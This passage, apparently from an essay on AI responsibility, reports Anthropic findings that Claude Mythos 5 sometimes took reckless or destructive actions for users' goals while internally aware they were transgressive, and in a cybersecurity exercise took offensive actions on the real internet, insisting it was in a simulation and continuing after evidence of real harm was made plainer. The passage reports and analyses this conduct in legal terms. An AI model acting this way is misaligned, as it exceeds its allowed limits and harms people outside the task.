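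Anthropic reported a similar finding for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and the company's analysis of its internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If that interpretation is right, training had not removed the gap between recognition and behaviour in one of the most capable models of the day.

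Another case relies on a model's written reasoning rather than its internal features. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 taking offensive actions on the real internet during an exercise. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence plainer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but continued. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who acted this way, treating harm as possible but not practically certain, would be closer to recklessness than to knowledge. Anthropic also notes that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, which suggests that the harm was a by-product of the task rather than its aim.
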